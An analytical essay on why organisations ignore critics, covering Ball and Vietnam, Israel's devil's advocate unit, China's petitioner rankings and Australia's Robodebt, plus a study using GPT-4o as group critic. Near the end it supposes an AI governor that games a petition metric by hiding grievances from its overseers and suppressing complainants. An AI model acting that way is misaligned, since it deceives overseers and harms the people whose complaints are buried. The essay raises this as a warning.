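A devil's advocate might set off the same process, since questioning the popular choice gives others a reason to mention what they know. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon tested the technique on a hidden-information task and reported results in its favor. An appointed critic has more to work with in such a task, because group members have useful facts they haven't yet shared. When everyone has the same facts, the critic can add only arguments, and the others may respond by thinking of more reasons for their first choice.

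This limits what a governor could learn from an appointed critic. An official who plays devil's advocate about a new benefit form may get colleagues to voice doubts they had kept to themselves. But if none of them knows that applicants cannot open the form on a phone, the exercise is unlikely to uncover the problem, whereas an applicant who has tried to open it can tell them.

### George Ball and the Vietnam War

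Laboratory groups usually meet once, but government officials can hear from the same critic for years and get used to the criticism. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, saw this happen during the Vietnam War and later described it in The Atlantic.

The main dissenter was George Ball, a senior State Department official who believed what he was arguing. In 1961 he had warned President Kennedy that the United States would have three hundred thousand men in Vietnam within five years, and Kennedy told him he was crazy. The United States had more than three hundred thousand men there by the end of 1966.

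Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, recalls that once Ball began to express doubts under President Johnson, his colleagues encouraged him to become the administration's in-house devil's advocate. As the war grew, they regularly asked him to speak. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt good because they had given the case against the war a full hearing. The escalation then continued, and Thomson called this process "the domestication of dissenters".

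Ball was in much the same position as the advocate in Nemeth's experiment who everyone knew believed the assigned view. Albert Hirschman, the economist who distinguished exit from voice, used Thomson's account to explain why such a role weakens a critic. Once dissent becomes someone's recognized role, the others know what that person will say and can discount it in advance, without wondering whether a respected colleague has noticed something new. Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with the affectionate joke "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing", so everyone knew what to expect before Moyers spoke.

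Ball could have resigned and criticized the war in public. Thomson thought officials rarely did this because they wanted to stay "effective". They kept quiet on one issue to preserve their influence on the next, and told themselves they could prevent a few bad things by staying. He also noted that an American official who resigned, unlike a British minister, had no seat in the legislature to return to. Ball left in the fall of 1966 and, according to The New York Review of Books, was careful to say he had resigned in discouragement over the war, not in protest against it.

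The administration also used its doubters to deal with the public, because they understood the war's opponents. One of Thomson's colleagues spent three-quarters of his working time answering critics' letters, drafting conciliatory passages for speeches, and meeting Quakers, clergy and housewives who were angry about the war. The doubters had orders to keep such people away from the busy officials who made policy. Thomson himself had to write a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

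This pacification depended on officials who agreed with the complaints. A delegation that met a sympathetic official might well go home believing that the government was listening, but the official's job was to keep the people who could change the policy from having to change it.

Thomson's account does not prove that making Ball an official dissenter caused his failure. Thomson was a participant writing while the war was still going on, and Johnson may have listened carefully and disagreed. Thomson also allowed that things might have gotten worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. But the Church required a finding that its promoter's objections had been answered before it went ahead, while the administration could send more troops without any such finding about Ball's.

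### A language model as the critic

A language model could play devil's advocate where a person might worry about their career. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), using groups where one member had good reason to keep quiet. They assigned 48 people recruited in South Korea to twelve online groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Seniors were to receive a gift card worth 20,000 won and juniors one worth 15,000, plus another 5,000 if the seniors decided afterwards that the junior had earned it. In the end everyone received 20,000.

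The groups had to choose an employee to promote and a company to work with. To encourage disagreement, the researchers told seniors that their situation called for stability and told juniors that theirs called for ambitious choices. Each group completed one task on its own and one with a program that used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since surpassed by much stronger ones. After about every eight messages, the program summarized the emerging opinion and posted an argument against it. A separate part of the program checked that these arguments were not repetitive.

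People were more satisfied when the model took part. On a seven-point scale, their average rating of the decision process rose from 5.10 to 5.55, and of the outcome from 5.31 to 5.89. Juniors' rating of the outcome rose most, from 4.08 to 4.96. The study's main question, though, was whether people would feel safer speaking up. Juniors' score for this rose from 3.67 to 4.08, too little to distinguish from chance in such a small study, and they still felt much less safe than the seniors.

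In interviews, some juniors said the model made them feel less alone in holding a different opinion. The model may therefore help an authentic dissenter even if its own arguments persuade nobody. Lee and colleagues also thought it worked mostly by making the atmosphere more open. One senior, however, found it a useful trigger at first but increasingly ignored it. The tasks lasted only twenty minutes each, whereas Ball's colleagues had years to get used to him.

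The experiment did not measure whether the groups made better decisions, and the tasks had no correct answer. Satisfaction is a poor measure of decision quality, because people can be pleased that someone raised objections without learning anything from them. According to Thomson, the meetings where Ball spoke also left everyone feeling good. An administration that judged its devil's advocate by how people felt afterwards might keep one for years without changing any policy.

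## Israel's devil's advocate unit, 1973 to 2023

George Ball became the Johnson administration's critic informally, because his colleagues encouraged him. Israel's military intelligence gave that role to a permanent department after a surprise attack in October 1973. The department was still operating when Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that ruled Gaza, surprised Israel again on October 7, 2023. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

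### A department for the opposite view

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. Aman, the army branch that is Israel's main intelligence agency, had not expected a war. Kuperwasser's Hebrew chapter *The Perfect Storm* (2025) explains that Aman thought Egypt would wait until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel. Aman kept this belief despite information that President Anwar Sadat had told his generals in October 1972 that Egypt would fight with the weapons it already had.

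A commission under Shimon Agranat, Israel's chief justice, investigated the failure. Roll (2025) writes in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* that the commission found Aman's dominance over threat assessment to be a primary cause. It wanted the foreign ministry and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, to do more analysis. According to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later*, the commission also recommended the devil's advocate unit, though Roll does not include it in his list of four recommendations. Israelis know the unit as *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase that means roughly "the opposite is more likely".

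A red team attacks its own side's plans as an adversary would. In *The Devil's Advocate*, a history of the Israeli unit, Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza (2023) trace the term "red team" to the Cold War, when red stood for the Soviet side. They think it suits the unit better than "devil's advocate" does.

Yosef Kuperwasser headed Aman's research division, the main target of the unit's criticism, until 2006. His *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) describes how the unit worked. Its officers criticized assessments by Aman's analysts and wrote papers arguing for different conclusions. They also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that the defense establishment considered unlikely. Their memos went directly to the head of Aman and all major decision makers, so the officers did not need the analysts' permission to disagree.

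Aman also gave analysts a way to express authentic dissent. In 1973 a junior officer named Binyamin Siman-Tov warned of war, and his superiors ignored him. Aman later allowed any analyst to write a "different opinion" memo disputing the official assessment. Analysts seldom wrote them, and Kuperwasser suggested in 2007 that the official assessments might already have taken their views into account.

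He called Israel's experience with the devil's advocate relatively positive because it had forced analysts to think better. But he accepted that it might make them cling harder to their original view, as Nemeth's experiments on appointed critics suggest. In one of Aman's own training exercises, officers gave an opinion on a current problem and then read twenty further pieces of information, some for and some against it. Hardly anyone changed their mind, and the officers rated the pieces that agreed with them as the most reliable.

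### Four warnings in one week

In January 2024 Channel 12, an Israeli broadcaster, reported on a letter that the head of the unit had written the previous month. According to the Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, he had challenged Aman's basic assessment that Hamas wanted to keep Gaza quiet. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery.

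He made the argument in writing on September 21 and 26. By his account, both notes went to decision makers throughout the army and the government. He also presented the argument in a speech at Aman's annual strategic assessment meeting on September 26 and at a weekly discussion attended by the head of Aman on September 27. The press reported four warnings in the three weeks before the attack. All four came within seven days, the last of them ten days before the attack.

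This account rests on the officer's own letter, not an official inquiry, and he wrote it when everyone in Aman had reason to show they had done their job. In a 2025 chapter, Kuperwasser treats it as unknown whether the unit ever disagreed with the analysts about Hamas's intentions. Still, the officer gave exact dates and claimed many recipients, so inventing the account would have been risky.

Even if the letter is accurate, the warning as reported gave no date or method, and a "confrontation" with Hamas could have meant another round of rocket fire. Someone who believed it would have had reason to worry about Gaza but would not have known that thousands of people were about to come through the fence.

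About two weeks before the attack, Yaron Finkelman, who headed the army's Southern Command, asked Aman to re-examine its view of Hamas. According to Kuperwasser, Aman gave the task to the head of the Palestinian desk in the research division instead of the devil's advocate unit, so the division was in effect reviewing its own work. The desk head concluded that Hamas still did not want an escalation.

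### What the junior ranks could see

Other people had more concrete evidence. Soldiers who watched the border reported that Hamas was digging holes and planting explosives along it. V., a noncommissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had noticed that Hamas was practicing an invasion plan that Israel had obtained in 2022 and called "Jericho Wall". The Jerusalem Post reported that shortly before the attack she wrote to several officers, including the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, that "the sword is coming". Her superiors had reportedly called the scenario imaginary.

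V. and the border observers were authentic dissenters, whose job was to report what they saw. They had no special right to contradict Aman, and their warnings did not get far up the chain of command. Ynet's *New revelations on Oct. 7 failures show incorrect assessments* reports that Aman's most senior officers have said V.'s document never reached them. Kuperwasser points out that she did not use the "different opinion" procedure, which he believes would have brought her warning to senior officers and obliged them to respond. Nobody published a "different opinion" memo on the eve of the attack.

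The head of the devil's advocate unit had the opposite problem. He could reach everyone, but he argued in his letter about why Hamas might want a fight, not about what its men were practicing. Anyone who saw both warnings would have known of a motive, a plan and preparations to carry it out.

### Why readers discount a frequent critic

The unit was small. *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of the history by Sternberg and colleagues at the Israeli research institute INSS, describes a widening gap between the unit's resources and the volume of intelligence it had to check. With more staff, the unit might have connected the diplomatic argument to V.'s evidence. But a staff shortage does not explain why readers ignored the warnings it did produce.

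Kuperwasser mainly attributes the unit's loss of influence over the years to people knowing that the opposite view it presented was not necessarily its own. Ball's colleagues could discount him because they knew what he would say. The unit's readers had a further reason to discount its papers, because they could not be sure the unit believed them. By September 2023 its head apparently did believe what he was writing, but he was sending his warning through an office that also routinely produced contrary papers.

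Readers may ignore a critic even when every warning is sincere. Suppose an enemy attacks a border twice in 1,000 weeks, and a critic warns of an attack in 100 of those weeks. One attack comes in a week with a warning, and the other in one of the 900 weeks without. Reinforcing the border costs $10 million a week and prevents $5 billion of damage if there is an attack.

| Policy | Cost of reinforcement | Damage prevented |
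|---|---|---|
| Ignore the critic | $0 | $0 |
| Reinforce after every warning | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Reinforce every week | $10 billion | $10 billion |

The best policy is to reinforce after every warning and at no other time, which leaves the army $4 billion better off even though 99 of the 100 warnings are false. An officer who held a command for four years would hear about twenty warnings. There is roughly an 80 percent chance that all of them would be false, in which case the officer could ignore every one and retire with a reputation for good judgment.

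A correct warning can also look false, because the enemy may call off its attack after noticing that the army has reinforced the border. Some reports suggest that this happened in the spring of 2023, when Hamas planned an attack for Passover but canceled it after seeing changes in Israel's deployment. The army then reportedly dismissed the episode as a false alarm.

The example assumes that warnings are more common when the danger is greater. If a critic has to produce contrary papers whether or not anything has changed, a warning carries less information. Readers who cannot tell a routine paper from a real alarm will discount both, perhaps sensibly.

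### A belief that everyone shared

Discounting does not explain everything, because dissenters who were not devil's advocates also failed to persuade. Roll writes that some people dissented in 2023, as in 1973, and that more authoritative figures firmly rejected their views. Israel's political leaders shared the common belief that Hamas valued its rule over Gaza too much to risk a war, and had built much of their policy toward the Palestinians on it. Accepting the warning would have meant admitting that the policy had failed.

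Israel had also tried to avoid depending on a single opinion. Kuperwasser counts at least five bodies with some responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza, in Aman, the army's regional commands and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service. They used similar information and methods. Having several of them produced little disagreement, and all five were wrong.

Fear of upsetting politicians seems a less likely explanation, because Aman was willing to deliver bad news that it believed. Kuperwasser notes that it had sent the government four letters warning that Iran and its allies saw Israel as weakened by its internal disputes. But the letters were about Lebanon and the West Bank, and did not name Gaza as a likely source of attack.

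It also mattered that nobody had to act on the unit's papers. INSS reports that the unit was more effective when the head of Aman trusted the person who ran it, so its influence depended on the official it most needed to contradict. The Church's promoter of the faith could hold up a case until other people found his objections answered, but the power to delay decisions would not have helped in Gaza, where the mistake was to leave things as they were. The unit would have needed the power to start something, such as a search for more intelligence or a temporary reinforcement of the border.

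Requiring a reply might not have been enough either. Finkelman had the authority to demand a new assessment and got one, but the division that had written the old assessment also wrote the new one.

### The last night

In the hours before the October 7 attack, Israeli intelligence noticed that Hamas fighters had activated Israeli SIM cards. *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026) reports that Herzi Halevi, the army's chief of staff, learned of the activations at 3:20 in the morning and was told that all intelligence officials agreed Hamas was in its normal routine. He wrote himself a note that began "Do not think this is nothing." He then held a telephone conference with Finkelman, the head of operations, his bureau chief and an intelligence aide, none of whom had the job of arguing that an attack was coming.

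Halevi ordered some reinforcements, though officers did not carry out all of his orders. The army also feared that visible preparations would reveal to Hamas that Israel was tracking the SIM cards, so commanders told their units to keep a low profile. Overconfidence may therefore not fully explain the response, since an officer who took the signs seriously might still have kept quiet to protect the source. But the source was valuable because it could warn of an attack, and the commanders would probably have risked exposing it if they had thought an attack likely.

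### What the inquiries found

The army published parts of its investigation in early 2025. According to Roll, the army concluded that the belief that Hamas was deterred had kept Aman's officers from interpreting the preparations correctly. They had contrary evidence, even in the last few hours, but did not use it to challenge their assumptions, which is the failure Aman had created the devil's advocate unit to prevent.

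According to Israel Hayom, a group of experts then reviewed 25 of the army's investigations and rejected five, including those into the mistaken belief about Hamas and the night before the attack. The army's chief of staff later appointed a retired general, Roni Numa, to find out what had happened to intelligence about Hamas's attack plans since 2018. The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel* notes that the first investigations had left this subject out.

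Most of the review committee's recommendations were broader than the unit. Of the five that Israel National News lists, the closest to the unit's work was to continue reforming Aman, with early warning as a top priority. This could mean a stronger devil's advocate, but it does not itself give the unit more staff or require anyone to answer it. A reform under a previous head of Aman had made the unit a civilian body, and that did not prevent the failure. Dozens of Aman's reservists have since complained to the state comptroller that the organization still silences dissent, according to Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*.

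Sternberg and colleagues would judge the unit by whether it makes analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence, not by whether its predictions come true. This standard has some merit because the unit's successes are harder to see than its failures. A warning that improves an assessment leaves no disaster to investigate. But the unit could have met this standard in 2023 even though Israel failed to anticipate the Hamas attack of October 7.

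The accuracy argument should have worked well here, because everyone in Aman wanted to prevent an attack and missing it was an error of means. Aman had kept the role of internal critic for fifty years and, if the critic's letter is right, let him tell every decision maker that Aman's main assumption about Hamas was wrong. The decision makers received the warning but still believed the assumption.

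## China's ranking of provinces by number of petitioners

Israel's internal critic could write directly to the people in charge, but in China local officials have often kept complaints from reaching the central government. For about eight years, the central government gave them a reason to do so by ranking provinces on how many of their residents caused trouble in Beijing while seeking justice.

### What central leaders wanted from petitions

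People in China with a grievance against an official can take it to a petition office, in writing or in person. Party and government bodies run these offices at every level from the county to the capital. The CECC, a US government commission on China, reported in *Chinese Petitioning System Offers a Dysfunctional Alternative* (2004) that agencies received more than 10 million petitions in 2003, while the courts handled 6 million cases.

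*Petitioning Beijing* (Li, Liu and O'Brien, 2012) traces petitioning in China to appeals to the emperor. In the traditional stories, local officials refuse to right a wrong, the victim endures great hardship to reach the capital, and a wise emperor steps in. The Communist Party began its own version in 1951 and later made petitioning a constitutional right. Li and colleagues explain that petitions help central leaders monitor local officials and deal with misconduct that could damage the regime's legitimacy. Martin Dimitrov's *What the Party Wanted to Know*, a study of communist Bulgaria, argues that communist leaders rely mainly on complaints rather than elections to learn where policies are failing, who is corrupt and how far people trust the government.

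A petition system is one answer to Popper's point that even a benevolent dictator will not easily hear complaints. It supplies information, but petitioners cannot force a proper reply or remove anyone from office. Visitors to the State Bureau of Letters and Visits, the main national office, filled out a form, had a short interview and usually received a referral to a government office back home. Some local officials ignored these referrals. Petition offices often sent referrals to the people the petitioner had accused, who could then retaliate.

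Going to Beijing could still be worthwhile. Li and colleagues cite a study of 644 cases by the political scientist Xi Chen, in which petitions to higher levels were 13.8 times more likely to get a "procedurally effective response".

### How the ranking worked

In the summer of 2003, registrations at the State Bureau were nearly 60 percent higher than a year earlier, and they grew by another 58 percent in 2004. China's new leaders, Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao, tolerated the crowds at first and asked the city to subsidize free bus rides to the ministries. Li and colleagues think the leaders probably did so because the petitioners made the previous leadership look bad.

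Many petitioners got nowhere, and some turned to protest. They wore shirts printed with the character for "wronged", knelt in Tiananmen Square or pretended to storm government gates, and some set themselves on fire. Officials called such acts "non-normal petitioning". From September 2004, police took people caught doing so to Majialou, a walled compound in a Beijing suburb, where staff registered them and told their home governments to fetch them. Officials who came had to sign a contract promising to make the person stop petitioning. Some local officials ignored the calls, and others collected the petitioners but let them go once they were outside.

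Local officials became more cooperative after a central committee began issuing monthly circulars in late 2004 that ranked every province by the number of non-normal cases registered at Majialou. A bad ranking had little immediate effect on how superiors rated a provincial leader's current work, but it could count against the leader when they were considered for promotion.

Nearly every province then ranked its prefectures, the next level down, and the pressure reached the counties. The central committee counted disruptive petitioners, but the provinces used a broader measure. They counted petitions registered in Beijing, with special attention to the disruptive ones, so even a villager who waited quietly for a registration form could now harm a county leader's career.

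In 2006, central directives made control of non-normal petitioning a "hard target". Officials who missed it risked penalties ranging from a smaller bonus to dismissal, expulsion from the Party and criminal prosecution. Ambitious superiors added to the pressure. In Henan province, one prefecture's party secretary wanted a seat on the provincial standing committee and reportedly feared that rivals would exploit the prefecture's poor ranking. A county official there admitted in a speech that earlier punishments had been "loud thunder with few rain drops", and warned that this was no longer acceptable.

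### How counties lowered the count

Some local governments worked hard to settle cases. In Hebei province, a county party secretary met farmers who had complained in Beijing about embezzlement. He made the village's party secretary read out a resignation letter and then stay silent while the farmers berated him. More often, officials began with threats and then offered modest compensation, described as poverty relief, on condition that the petitioner stop for good. The compensation might repair part of the damage, but officials offered it mainly to end the complaints.

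Li and colleagues found several reasons why officials avoided full redress. Fixing a predecessor's mistake earned little credit and could make an enemy. In Guizhou province, a farmer's son died after a beating in custody, and a police chief told the farmer he could not win because more than 100 officials would have to lose their jobs. Some petitioners complained about officials in another province, whom their own government had no authority over, and others made impossible demands. Even so, one party secretary accepted the State Bureau's estimate that 80 percent of petitioners were reasonable.

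Redress could also be expensive even when the individual claim was small. A man in Jilin province asked a city to refund 20,000 yuan that his mother had paid for retirement insurance after someone misled her. The city admitted the request was not unreasonable but refused it, because it feared tens of thousands of other retired workers would ask for the same.

When the penalties hardened in 2006, most local governments turned to force, sending police and staff to catch petitioners before they could register. Some of these "retrievers" posed as petitioners and listened for accents from their own area. They often held the people they caught in "black jails", many of them in the basements of local governments' Beijing offices. Retrievers also paid those from other provinces to beat petitioners for them, so that the victims would not recognize their attackers. At home, officials kept persistent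 petitioners under 24-hour watch, checked passengers at railway stations, and sent some people to labor camps or mental hospitals. When a researcher asked one retriever whether this was legal, he replied, "Who cares anything about the law?" and compared it to birth control, an earlier hard target.

As a last resort, local officials bribed staff at the State Bureau and Majialou to delete computer registrations before they became permanent. They also bribed Beijing police to hand over detained petitioners without taking them to Majialou. Police officers in Beijing put the price at 2,000 to 40,000 yuan per petitioner. Two county officials in Henan told their subordinates that deleting a registration cost money but leaving it in place was politically damaging.

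Even at the highest price, deleting a registration cost far less than paying the Jilin insurance claims. Refunding 20,000 retired workers would have cost 400 million yuan, enough to delete 10,000 registrations.

Much of this evidence comes from people with a grievance, since Li and colleagues interviewed 30 petitioners but only three police officers and three local officials. They also quote internal speeches and documents, though, and a criminal case later supported the claim about deleted records. In 2015 a court sentenced Xu Jie, a former deputy head of the State Bureau, to 13 years in prison for taking 5.5 million yuan in bribes. According to the South China Morning Post's *Corruption at top rung of China’s ancient petition system*, he and his subordinates had helped local offices alter case details so that the cases never appeared in the records.

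### What the falling numbers meant

At the end of 2006, the State Bureau recorded its first fall in registered petitions since it opened in 2000. Police and long-time petitioners estimated that the number of petitioners living in Beijing fell by about two-thirds between 2004 and the end of 2008.

The fall is very weak evidence that grievances declined, because a county lowered its count just as much by locking up a petitioner or deleting a registration as by solving the problem. The earlier rise is not good evidence that officials had started behaving worse, either. Li and colleagues argue that injustice did not deepen materially just before 2003, and they attribute the surge mainly to hope, because Hu and Wen had presented themselves as friends of the people whom economic reform had left behind. The government had also abolished a detention system that made it risky for petitioners to stay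 in the capital. A rising count can be a sign of trust, since people complain more when they expect someone to listen.

The central government had therefore damaged its own source of information. It wanted to know what county officials were doing wrong, but it gave them a target they could meet by hiding it. The counties did not share the loss, since they usually knew what their petitioners were complaining about, and many officials expected to move to another post before repression caused serious trouble.

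Dishonest subordinates misled central leaders, but the leaders also wanted quiet streets in the capital. Nicholas Bequelin of Human Rights Watch, quoted by China Digital Times, thought they were telling local officials to keep petitioners out of Beijing without saying how. Ranking provinces by their number of disruptive petitioners helped keep the capital quiet but was a poor way to get information, because the people disturbing the peace were often the ones who knew about the misconduct.

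Officials also hide complaints when they have no such ranking to worry about. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen 2018) analyzed leaked emails from the propaganda department of a prefecture in south central China. Between 2012 and 2014, the department wrote 643 reports on 3,423 online complaints, sending some to the province and keeping others within the prefecture. It was less likely to pass on accusations against the prefecture's own government than complaints about matters such as schools and pollution. It also tended to hold back accusations against counties with workplace or birthplace ties to the prefecture's leaders, and was more likely to pass on accusations against unconnected counties.

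Most of these complaints stayed on public websites, where provincial officials could have read them. The department misled its superiors mostly by leaving complaints out, rather than by inventing or changing them. Pan and Chen point out that omission may be harder to punish than a false report, since every complaint the province received was real.

### After the national ranking

Li Gao, another deputy head of the bureau, announced the end of the ranking at a press conference in November 2013. SHINE's *Reform for petition system to alleviate social tensions* quotes him as saying the bureau had stopped making the lists in February and now reported abnormal petitions only to the local authorities concerned. The South China Morning Post's *Controversial list of 'illegal' petitioners is halted* dates the order to stop slightly later, after new national leaders took office in March. Officials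 also promised to expand online petitioning and to send legal disputes to the courts. *Web-based petitioning system key to reforms* (Zhao and An, 2013) reported that the Party's disciplinary body announced on the same day that it was investigating Xu Jie.

Duan Feng, deputy director of a petition office in a western province, welcomed the change. He said in SHINE's *Make your plea* that his staff could now focus on handling complaints instead of stemming them.

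But cities could still make their own rankings. In May 2013 the party secretary of Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, proposed a monthly ranking of the city's counties and districts by abnormal and mass petitions. According to a newspaper column translated by Dui Hua, a human rights organization, officials from the two worst places would have to come "to tea", a euphemism for a disciplinary talk. After a second month in the top two, they would have to meet the party secretary. Officials whose district topped the list for three months in a row could lose their posts.

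The party secretary said he wanted officials to resolve problems locally. Yao Wenhui, who wrote the column, replied that the national ranking had the same aim, but that superiors had ended up judging officials by how many petitioners they "resolved". Yao also doubted that abolishing every ranking would be enough. Most petitions accuse local governments, which would want to block them anyway.

Later national figures are also hard to interpret. State media reported that petitions fell by a quarter between 2013 and 2016, but the South China Morning Post's *Fewer Chinese citizens filing petitions against authorities* notes that the authorities withheld the actual numbers. The fall followed a campaign to send disputes to court and a crackdown on rights lawyers.

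### Scoring officials on their replies

A government could try to avoid the problem by scoring officials on how they treat complaints. *Mechanical Responsiveness* (Hu, Gong and Zhao, 2025) studies a district of 1.12 million people that did much of this, using 861 petitions from the district's website and interviews with 28 petition officials, 22 petitioners and others. Superiors there appraise officials on how promptly they handle petitions, how many they answer and how satisfied the public is. Superiors also consider how many people petition repeatedly, so part of the old approach survives.

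Hu and colleagues sorted the government's responses into three kinds:

| What officials did | Share of petitions | Satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replied and addressed the problem | 31.2% | 92.1% |
| Replied and took some action, but might not solve the problem | 37.8% | 62.3% |
| Replied without taking any action | 31.0% | 31.3% |

The satisfaction rates are rough because only 409 of the petitions had ratings and any citizen could rate any case. But they suggest that people can tell a reply from a solution, which makes satisfaction a better proxy metric than the number of replies. An official can still raise the score without solving anything, for example by inspecting a cracked wall and advising its owner to go to court.

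The district's annual completion rate was 91 percent. A petition official explained that "completion" usually meant telling petitioners the outcome, whether or not they got what they had asked for. Officials must reply to users of the district's petition app within seven days, but they have much more freedom over what they say. When residents asked the government to dismantle chemical plants that were emitting toxic gas, it replied with news about a rural housing project.

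Officials did solve some problems. They cleared garbage from a riverbank within a week, and they got a construction site owner to agree to pay overdue wages after finding he owed more than 130 migrant workers. They did best with requests for information, such as how to get health insurance for a newborn. They fully dealt with 86 percent of these, but only 10 percent of transportation complaints. The website leaves out sensitive cases and almost never shows disputes over relocation, so the share of all petitions that officials resolve is probably lower than the table suggests.

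Fear of punishment can make officials more responsive. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, sent online requests to 2,103 county governments. About a third responded to an ordinary request, and more did so when the writer threatened to tell their superiors. But the officials who answer petitions often lack the power to provide a remedy. *Engagement without Resolution* (He, 2025), based on interviews with more than 60 officials in a district of another large city, found that the lowest levels of government increasingly have to answer for complaints, while departments higher up keep most of the enforcement powers needed to resolve them.

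Punishment can also make officials more distant with petitioners. In the district that Hu and colleagues studied, a new receptionist told one of the unpaid workers that he would have to wait up to ten days for his wages, as the mediation agreement allowed. He complained about her attitude, and her superiors disciplined her. She concluded that staff should be "cold and neutral" with petitioners. Although officials now answered more petitions, more people took their complaints to higher levels of government. The national media still praised the petition office, and its top leaders were promoted.

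### Whether a single AI would escape the problem

Suppose that one AI system replaced the central leaders, the county officials and the petition clerks. It would have no promotion prospects or predecessors to protect, and no reason to bribe anyone to delete a record. It could also order a repair as soon as it confirmed a complaint, which the petition offices in both recent studies could not do. If the trouble in China came from officials whose interests differed from the central government's, a governor without such officials should avoid it.

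But the counties already knew whom the police had beaten and who was owed money, and they silenced petitioners because that was easier than resolving their grievances. An AI would be in the same position if human overseers scored it on the number of petitioners. It could keep a perfect private record of every grievance while showing its overseers a falling count. The overseers would then have the same conflict with the AI that the central government had with its agents.

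Removing the overseers would not help if the AI's own objective were to keep the capital quiet. The counties' self-interest at least made repression expensive and unreliable, because retrievers missed people, clerks wanted bribes, and some officials let petitioners go. A single system that controlled the police and the records could silence people with fewer mistakes.

A single AI might also have something like subordinates if it divided the work of government among many programs. If it scored each program on its own results, the one that handled complaints in a county could gain by hiding them from the program that supervised it. Programs that all pursued the same overall result would have no such reason to hide complaints, but they would still depend on human police officers and clerks for much of their information, at least at first. More data would not necessarily solve this, since local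 officials in the prefecture Pan and Chen studied kept accusations out of their reports even when anyone could read the accusations online.

The Jilin insurance claim is a good test of the optimistic argument because the city's reason for refusing it had nothing to do with anyone's career. If an AI ran the city, repaying everyone with a similar claim would still cost perhaps 400 million yuan, and stopping one man from traveling to Beijing to petition would cost much less. The AI would have reason to spend the larger amount only if its objective counted the money the retired workers had lost, whether or not any of them complained.

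## Australia's automated debt scheme and the critics it outlasted

Petitioners in Beijing had little protection from officials who wanted them to stop. A few years later, Australians who disputed a welfare debt could turn to a tribunal, an ombudsman, Parliament, the press or the courts. Even so, between July 2015 and November 2019 their government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people through a program known as Robodebt. These figures come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* by Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who later approved compensation for them.

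### How averaging created a debt

By law, many Australian welfare payments depend on the recipient's income for each fortnight and shrink as that income rises. Recipients report what they earned each fortnight, while the tax office holds the totals that employers report. Before 2015, compliance officers reviewed the most suspicious mismatches between the two and often asked the recipient and the employer for details.

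Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that an automated comparison replaced this check. A computer spread the income on the tax record evenly over the fortnights it covered and compared the result with what the recipient had reported. The recipient had to explain any gap. If they didn't reply, or the explanation seemed unsatisfactory, the department assumed it had overpaid them, added a 10 percent "recovery fee" and began collecting, sometimes by seizing a tax refund.

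Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work. Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200. A casual worker earns $26,000 from one employer in the first half of the year. Then her shifts stop, and she claims the benefit for the second half, correctly reporting that she is earning nothing.

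| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Real income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | $200 |

The computer calculates an overpayment of $400 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,200 in total, and the fee brings the demand to $5,720. She owes nothing, but to prove it she has to produce her pay records for each fortnight, perhaps years later.

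The department had good reason to expect such mistakes. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* of the Robodebt Royal Commission, an internal analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from those calculated by hand. In a trial the following year, about 60 percent of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than it had assumed.

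### The savings target

The Department of Human Services paid welfare benefits and collected debts, while the Department of Social Services handled welfare policy and law. In January 2015 Scott Morrison, the new Minister for Social Services, said he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat" and linked his portfolio to the government's aim of balancing the budget. Officials in Human Services, already under pressure to pursue more overpayments, had an idea that suited these aims.

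In its May 2015 budget, the government counted on saving $1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, mostly by matching tax records against benefits. Later additions raised the budgeted savings to $4.772 billion for the period up to 2022. The government had therefore promised the money before anyone had shown that people owed it. The Royal Commission concluded that the focus on savings and numbers meant "it was never an option to stop".

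Money recovered was a proxy for overpayments corrected. The department could raise it by finding people who had been overpaid, but a false debt raised it just as much as a real one if the person paid.

### Legal advice that officials avoided

Lawyers in Social Services warned in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 Morrison signed a paper stating that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that officials would assess income the same way as before. The Royal Commission found that one senior official had set out to mislead Cabinet, and that Morrison had allowed it to happen by not asking why the legal problem had disappeared.

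Officials then avoided hearing the same warning again. In January 2017 the acting head of Human Services asked for advice on whether averaging was lawful. The Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the department's permanent head, told staff to stop working on his request because she feared the answer might reach the Ombudsman. Later that year she decided that a critical report by the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers should not be finished or delivered. In 2018 Social Services obtained and paid for advice from an outside law firm, but left it in draft and did not act on it.

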